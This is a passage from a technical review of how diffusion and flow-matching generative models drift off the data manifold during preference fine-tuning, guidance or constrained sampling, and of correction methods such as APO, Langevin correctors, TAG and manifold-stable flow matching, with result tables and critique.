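Han and colleagues tested FlowDPO on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and a rejected dip between them. They counted a sample as on the surface if its vertical distance from the surface was at most 0.15. The table shows some of their results after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

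| Training method | β | In the preferred regions | On the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO | 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO | 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO with a penalty for leaving the original model | 1 | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| FlowDPO with extra training on preferred examples | 1 | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Training on preferred examples only | – | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

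The first column gives the percentage of samples on the preferred side of the space, whatever their height. At β = 1, FlowDPO moved most samples to that side but left none on the surface.

Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO-weighted, which adds a term that penalises the network's error on the preferred example, most strongly near the end of sampling. For a simpler version, they prove that the loss on a noised preferred example is at least the squared distance between the example's reconstruction and the manifold. This guarantee applies only to training examples, not to generated samples. Training on preferred examples alone did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the protection comes from fitting those examples.

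For images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was fine-tuned on pairs chosen for accurate lettering. At a guidance weight of 3.5, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects appear correctly, from 0.63 to 0.46. ThermoDPO-weighted had a text score of 0.87 and a GenEval score of 0.65, while training only on preferred examples gave 0.74 and 0.70.

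Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 3.5 lowered the FlowDPO model's text score from 0.93 to 0.70, but raised the original model's from 0.36 to 0.59. Fine-tuning may have increased the difference between the conditional and unconditional networks' outputs, which guidance then amplified. The scores can't confirm this explanation because none of them measures distance from the manifold.

### Weighting normal and tangent errors differently

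Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, keep the comparison between preferred and rejected images but change how it measures errors. Standard preference training treats an error δ in the predicted noise the same in every direction. Their method, APO, replaces ‖δ‖² with

‖δ‖² + λ‖Jᵀδ‖²,

where J is the Jacobian of the original model's noise prediction and λ sets the strength of the extra term. The prediction changes quickly in normal directions and slowly in tangent ones. On a flat manifold whose data have variance 1 along it, with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, the new measure multiplies squared normal errors by about 81 and squared tangent errors by about 1.01. At high noise the two factors are nearly equal. To save memory, APO estimates the extra term by slightly perturbing the input in a random direction.

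APO gives the same extra weight to normal errors on the rejected image, so increasing those errors also lowers the loss faster. It may still keep samples near the manifold because β is in effect about 81 times larger in normal directions than in tangent ones, so the loss flattens after a much smaller normal error.

Wang and colleagues first tested APO on a circle in 32 dimensions, with the right half preferred. Standard preference training and two variants moved samples to the right but left many of them off the circle. With APO, the samples stayed close to the circle. The paper shows this in a plot of on- and off-manifold points during training but gives no table of distances.

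The experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL tracked FID against COCO photographs instead. FID generally rose under the other preference methods, while APO reduced it from about 20 to 16.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ended at 16.23 on SDXL. Keeping samples on the original model's manifold would not necessarily lower FID by itself, so part of the improvement may come from a better distribution of images. APO also preserved more diversity than standard preference training, and human raters preferred its SDXL images for realism in 78% of comparisons.

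Another test applied APO above a chosen noise level and standard preference training below it. Preference scores dropped most when APO no longer covered the middle of the noise range. Removing it from the lowest noise levels, where normal and tangent directions differ most, had a modest effect. Wang and colleagues explain that low-noise steps mainly refine textures and edges, which have little influence on preference scores. If so, those scores could fail to reflect small errors in the normal direction.

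## Methods that bring samples back to the manifold

Guidance, large steps and preference training can all push samples off the manifold. Some methods correct for this by adding corrections to an existing sampler, and others build a pull toward the manifold into the flow. Each relies on information about where the manifold is, such as a learned score, a classifier, nearby data points or an equation, and can be no more accurate than that information.

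### Langevin correctors as a soft projection

Because the score equals (D(x; σ) − x)/σ², a corrector's Langevin step of size ε moves the sample a fraction ε/(2σ²) of the way to the denoiser's output, then adds noise of size √ε. At low noise, the denoiser's output is close to the sample's projection onto the manifold, so each step is a partial projection followed by a small random move.

On a flat manifold with ε = 0.2σ², each corrector step removes 10% of a displacement in the normal direction. After 44 steps, 1% of it remains, along with the usual noise of about σ in each normal direction. Over the same steps, random moves carry the sample only about 3σ in any one tangent direction. A corrector can therefore repair off-manifold errors long before it redistributes samples along the manifold. However, it relies on the denoiser, so if the denoiser's output lies 0.01 off the manifold, the samples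 settle around that offset.

*Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* tests correctors on weather maps of the United States. A generative model fills in wind, temperature and dewpoint (a measure of humidity) from station readings, using guidance that reduces the mismatch with those readings. This guidance can make the map less realistic away from the stations. The benchmark compares a diffusion model and a flow-matching model with the same architecture and training data.

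The largest usable step setting for the corrector was about 0.02 with the flow model, compared with 0.1 with the diffusion model. If most of the score is normal to the manifold, these settings move a sample about 2% and 10% of the way to the denoiser's output. The paper attributes the difference to errors in the flow model's score, which grow near the end of sampling.

A separate test displaced samples by 0.01 in random directions and measured how much of the displacement remained at the end of sampling. For displacements in the middle of sampling, 14% remained with the flow model and its own corrector, 9% with the same flow path and the diffusion model's score in the corrector, and 7% with the full diffusion sampler.

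The table shows how much each model reduced the error of ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, at stations the sampler did not use. Both models took 128 main steps, with two corrector steps after each main step where indicated.

| Model | Stations in the dataset | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 11,849 | 30.3% | 35.4% |
| Flow matching | 11,849 | 32.8% | 34.9% |
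| Diffusion | 1,000 | 13.0% | 21.5% |
| Flow matching | 1,000 | 20.3% | 22.4% |

With all the stations and a more accurate solver, the flow model reached 35.7% without a corrector. The two approaches ended up about equal because the flow model needed less correction.

Part of the diffusion model's gain probably came from better use of the readings, since its corrector also repeated the guidance. At the stations that supplied the readings, the corrector raised the improvement from 40.6% to 48.1%. The flow model's improvement at those stations hardly changed (43.4% to 44.0%), so its smaller gain at other stations seems more likely to have come from correcting the map between readings. Neither result directly measures distance to the manifold. Each final map is an average of 16 samples, and an average of points on a curved manifold generally lies off it.

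### Temporal Alignment Guidance

A corrector may fail on the samples that need it most, because training says little about the score far from the noised data. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, report that ordinary correctors did little under external guidance and sometimes made samples worse. Their method, TAG, instead trains a small classifier to guess the noise level of a noisy example. During sampling, it adds a multiple of

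∇ log p(t | x)

to the score, where p(t | x) is the classifier's probability that sample x belongs to the current step t. If every noise level is equally common in training, this gradient equals the score at the current level minus the average score over all levels, weighted by how likely each one is given x. It pulls the sample toward the current level's distribution and pushes it away from the others.

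If the manifold in the CIFAR-10 example is flat, with 3,052 normal directions, a sample at σ = 0.1 should be about 5.5 from it. A sample 10% farther away looks like one at σ = 0.11. At a strength of 1, TAG adds about 17% to the score's pull toward the manifold for that sample, and almost nothing for a sample at the right distance.

In the same example, if a sample at σ = 0.1 has the right amount of noise but also a fixed displacement of 0.5 in one normal direction, its total distance from the manifold rises by only 0.4%. Even an exact classifier could barely detect this. At σ = 0.01, the same displacement raises the distance by 35%, so TAG could correct it later in sampling.

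Park and colleagues prove that TAG can lower an upper bound on the difference between the sample and data distributions, but this does not guarantee that the difference itself falls. In a toy test with two Gaussians, they pushed samples away from the data at every step. The samples ended far from the data without TAG and close to it with TAG.

They also disrupted an image model by adding noise of size 0.1 at every step. TAG lowered FID from 193.6 to 120.9 at a strength of 1, but only to 159.8 at a strength of 4. With noise of size 0.3, FID stayed above 360 at every strength. They measure off-manifold error by the average gap between the actual step and the step the classifier predicts. TAG reduced this gap too, but that is weak evidence because TAG follows the gradient of the same classifier. With noise of size 0.1, the gap was smallest at a strength of 2, where FID was worse than at 1.

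| Test | FID without TAG | FID with TAG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training-free guidance | 217.1 | 190.4 |
| CIFAR-10, guidance five times as strong | 384.8 | 347.8 |
| ImageNet, training-free guidance | 196.9 | 192.2 |
| CIFAR-10, no guidance, 1 step | 460.0 | 271.1 |
| CIFAR-10, no guidance, 5 steps | 158.6 | 118.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no guidance, 100 steps | 67.6 | 66.5 |

TAG helped most when sampling used very few steps, but the images were still very poor, with an FID of 271. In the guided tests at ordinary strength, the share of images that matched the requested class rose from 57.5% to 63.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 24.5% to 22.9% on ImageNet. Park and colleagues chose TAG's strength for each guided task by searching for the best results, which favours TAG in the comparison.

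Molecules provide a more direct test because they must obey chemical rules. When generation was guided toward a target polarizability, TAG raised a stability score from 28.4 to 96.4. In a similar test in the same paper, the score rose from 1.1 to 32.2, so the improvement appears large but the absolute level is uncertain.

### Manifold-Stable Flow Matching

Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki (2026), in *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching*, prescribe the normal part of the velocity and train a network only on the tangential part. With P(x) the projection of x onto the manifold, the velocity is

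v(x, t) = T w(x, t) − α(t)(x − P(x)),

where w is the network's output and T keeps only the part of it tangent to the manifold at P(x). They set α(t) = α₀ + β/(1 − t). Tangential motion does not change the distance to the manifold, so by time t this distance has shrunk to

e^(−α₀t) (1 − t)^β

of its initial value. With α₀ = 0 and β = 1, stopping at t = 0.999 leaves 0.1% of it.

The guarantee assumes an exact projection and a path that stays where the projection is unique and smooth. It does not depend on the network's accuracy, so even an untrained network would produce samples on the manifold. The samples can therefore still miss parts of the manifold or have the wrong density.

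If the manifold is unknown, the method fits a flat surface through each data point and its neighbours. The guarantee applies to the union of these surfaces, which can be much larger than the manifold. For a circle in the plane, the surfaces are tangent lines, and two tangent lines pass through every point outside the circle. With enough data points, a sample far outside the circle is almost on one of the fitted lines. The theorem that allows a sample to switch surfaces assumes that it always uses the closest one, and that rule would not bring this sample back to the circle. The method can instead use the surface fitted at the nearest data point, which would pull the sample toward the circle, but the theorem does not cover that choice.

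In a test on part of an ellipse, samples ended an average of 0.000001 from the fitted lines. Their error relative to the true ellipse was about 0.0001, still very small. The researchers also trained small networks to control robots in two tasks:

| Task | Success, ordinary flow matching | Success, manifold-stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 74% | 82% |
| Placing a square nut on a peg | 60% | 72% |

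In the nut task, each generated action includes a rotation matrix. The matrices' average deviation from valid rotations fell from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷. But the same final step projected both models' outputs onto valid rotations before the robot used them, so the validity of the executed rotations cannot explain the higher success rate. The increase could come from the choice of actions or from chance.

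On a flat manifold, the exact velocity in ordinary flow matching already pulls samples toward the manifold, so Nazerian and colleagues make too strong a claim when they argue that ordinary flow matching "provides no mechanism that pulls generated trajectories back to the manifold". The pull is the same as in their method with α₀ = 0 and β = 1, and they note that their training path is then the ordinary straight line. A network that learns this velocity with a constant error still brings samples to the manifold.

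Their own results also suggest that ordinary flow matching has such a pull. A random Gaussian matrix is typically more than 1 away from the nearest rotation, so a final deviation of 0.01 means the ordinary model removed most of the initial distance. However, ordinary flow matching does not guarantee that the network has learned the pull accurately. For example, a network with a limited slope loses part of the pull near the end of sampling.

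Nazerian and colleagues also require the distance to the manifold to shrink at every moment, which is stricter than necessary. For uniform data on the unit circle, consider a sample at radius 0.95 when t = 0.5. The average clean point given this sample is at radius 0.68, so the exact flow first moves the sample farther from the circle, yet it still produces the correct distribution.

### Manifold Attracting Flow Matching

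Some requirements become known only after training, such as new sensor readings or a fixed total energy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching*, impose requirements of the form C(x) = 0 on a pretrained flow model without retraining it. Their sampler keeps an anchor a, which is its current estimate of the finished sample, and combines it with the starting noise x₀ to form the network's input:

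x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a.

The network then predicts a clean point D, and the anchor moves according to

da/dt = γT(D − a) − κJ⁺C(a).

Here J is the Jacobian of C, J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and T keeps the part of the motion that leaves C unchanged to first order. The rates γ and κ control how quickly the anchor follows the network and satisfies the constraint. For sparse sensor readings, an optional guidance term helps adjust the values between sensors.

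If the constraints are independent and the calculation is exact, the constraint violation C(a) at the anchor a shrinks exponentially at rate κ, whatever the network predicts. With finite steps, a curved constraint adds an error that shrinks with the step size. The built-in correction moves the anchor toward the constraint set, but only the network's predictions keep it near the data manifold, so the guarantee does not cover off-manifold error.

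One test separates meeting a constraint from staying on the manifold. The model was trained on points spread evenly over the unit sphere, and the constraint required z = 0, so valid samples lie on a circle. Setting z to zero in ordinary samples puts them all in the plane but leaves most inside the circle. For a perfect model, their average distance from the circle would be 1 − π/4, or about 0.215; the measured average was 0.216. Only 6.5% of these samples met the paper's tolerances for both the plane and the sphere, compared with 73.0% for the new method.

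The other tests used physical equations. For time-dependent systems, Chen and colleagues started a numerical solver from each sample's own initial state and measured how much the rest of the sample differed from the solution. For the Poisson equation, which links a field to its source, they solved for the field from the generated source. The table gives the relative differences. The ordinary samples violated the added constraint in every case.

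| Test and constraint | Ordinary flow | Ordinary flow with final projection | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 64 sensor readings | 1.13% | 22.7% | 1.70% |
| Poisson, 256 sensor readings | 1.13% | 46.3% | 2.25% |
| Burgers fluid equation, fixed mean | 1.13% | 27.0% | 0.97% |
| Reaction and diffusion, fixed mass | 1.31% | 10.4% | 2.74% |
| Euler fluid equation, fixed energy | 3.68% | 3.62% | 2.94% |

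Projection onto the sensor readings changes the field only at the sensors, which can create isolated jumps that violate the equation, and more sensors create more jumps. The new method avoids most of this damage because the network can adjust the rest of the sample while the anchor approaches the constraint. Keeping a record of earlier predictions in the anchor also reduces error. Replacing the tangential part of the anchor with the latest prediction at each step raised the Burgers error from 0.97% to 7.68%, although the samples met the constraint equally well.

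The method assumes that some points on the data's support satisfy the constraint. One experiment violated this assumption by requiring fluid flows with twice the training energy. Every training flow had the same energy, so no sample could meet this target and stay on the support. After a final projection, the samples had the required energy, but their errors rose to about 10%.

### Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization

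Engineers can improve a 3D shape by changing the list of numbers, or latent code, from which a generative model builds it. Following the gradient of an objective such as lower drag can push the code off the manifold of valid shapes. Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, alternate several gradient steps with a correction by a flow-matching model. The correction mixes the code y with fresh noise z,

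x = (1 − τ)y + τz,

then runs the flow from t = 1 − τ to t = 1. They guide the flow toward the objective value that the gradient steps reached, because an unguided correction tends to undo the improvement.

On a flat manifold, an exact flow would remove the normal displacement completely. A learned flow needs enough noise to hide the displacement, or its input won't resemble its training data. But more noise erases more of the original shape.

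The table compares methods after each had improved the objective by the same percentage. Each value is the distance between features of images rendered from the optimised shapes and from real test shapes, where lower is better.

| Shape model and task | Gradient steps only | Best competing method | Flow-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSDF, chairs with less volume | 47.4 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| 3DShape2VecSet, chairs with less volume | 88.1 | 32.7 | 31.8 |
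| 3DShape2VecSet, cars with 30% less drag | 132.8 | 100.2 | 89.1 |
| Hunyuan3D, stiffer chairs | 68.2 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Hunyuan3D, stiffer bicycles | 43.1 | 21.1 | 20.7 |

Flow correction had no clear benefit with DeepSDF, which Seiler and colleagues attribute to DeepSDF's small latent space, where drift is less severe. Its latent codes have 256 numbers, compared with 2,048 for 3DShape2VecSet in the chair test and 262,144 for Hunyuan3D. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, and flow correction had only a slight advantage for bicycles despite Hunyuan3D's very large codes.

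These distances cannot separate invalid shapes from valid but unusual ones. A chair with 70% less volume should look different from a typical chair even if it is valid. Flow correction can also move a shape along the manifold, and in one drag test an SUV came to resemble a sedan. The method adds computation because every correction runs the flow model several times.

### What projection cannot repair

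Projection moves each sample to a point on the manifold, regardless of how likely that point is under the data distribution. If 80% of samples lie near the upper half of a circle when only 50% should, projecting them onto the circle leaves 80% on the upper half. Projection changes the Wasserstein distance W₁ between samples and data by at most the average distance it moves the samples.

Chen and colleagues' fluid tests illustrate this limit. A final projection reduced their method's mean energy error from about 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the distributional error, a Wasserstein distance averaged over many one-dimensional projections, stayed at 0.0712 for the Euler equation and 0.0533 for a related system with controlled energy. Kinetic energy depends on the square of velocity, so the projection changed velocities by only a few parts per million. Projecting ordinary samples required changes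 of nearly 1%, but also left their distributional errors unchanged, at 0.0662 and 0.0495.

More physically consistent samples can have a worse distribution. In the Burgers test, the new method's samples violated the fluid equation much less than ordinary samples projected at the end, but their distributional error was twice as large (0.157 versus 0.078). Their fluctuations were too small, and the standard deviations across the samples were off by 46%, compared with 9% for the projected samples.

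Chen and colleagues leave open how to match a chosen distribution on the constraint set. The constraint alone does not determine that distribution. Suppose the data are uniform on a unit square and the constraint selects the bottom edge, y = 0. Keeping only points with y below a tiny threshold gives a uniform distribution along the edge. The equation y/(1 + x) = 0 selects the same edge, but applying the same threshold to y/(1 + x) makes the right end twice as likely as the left.
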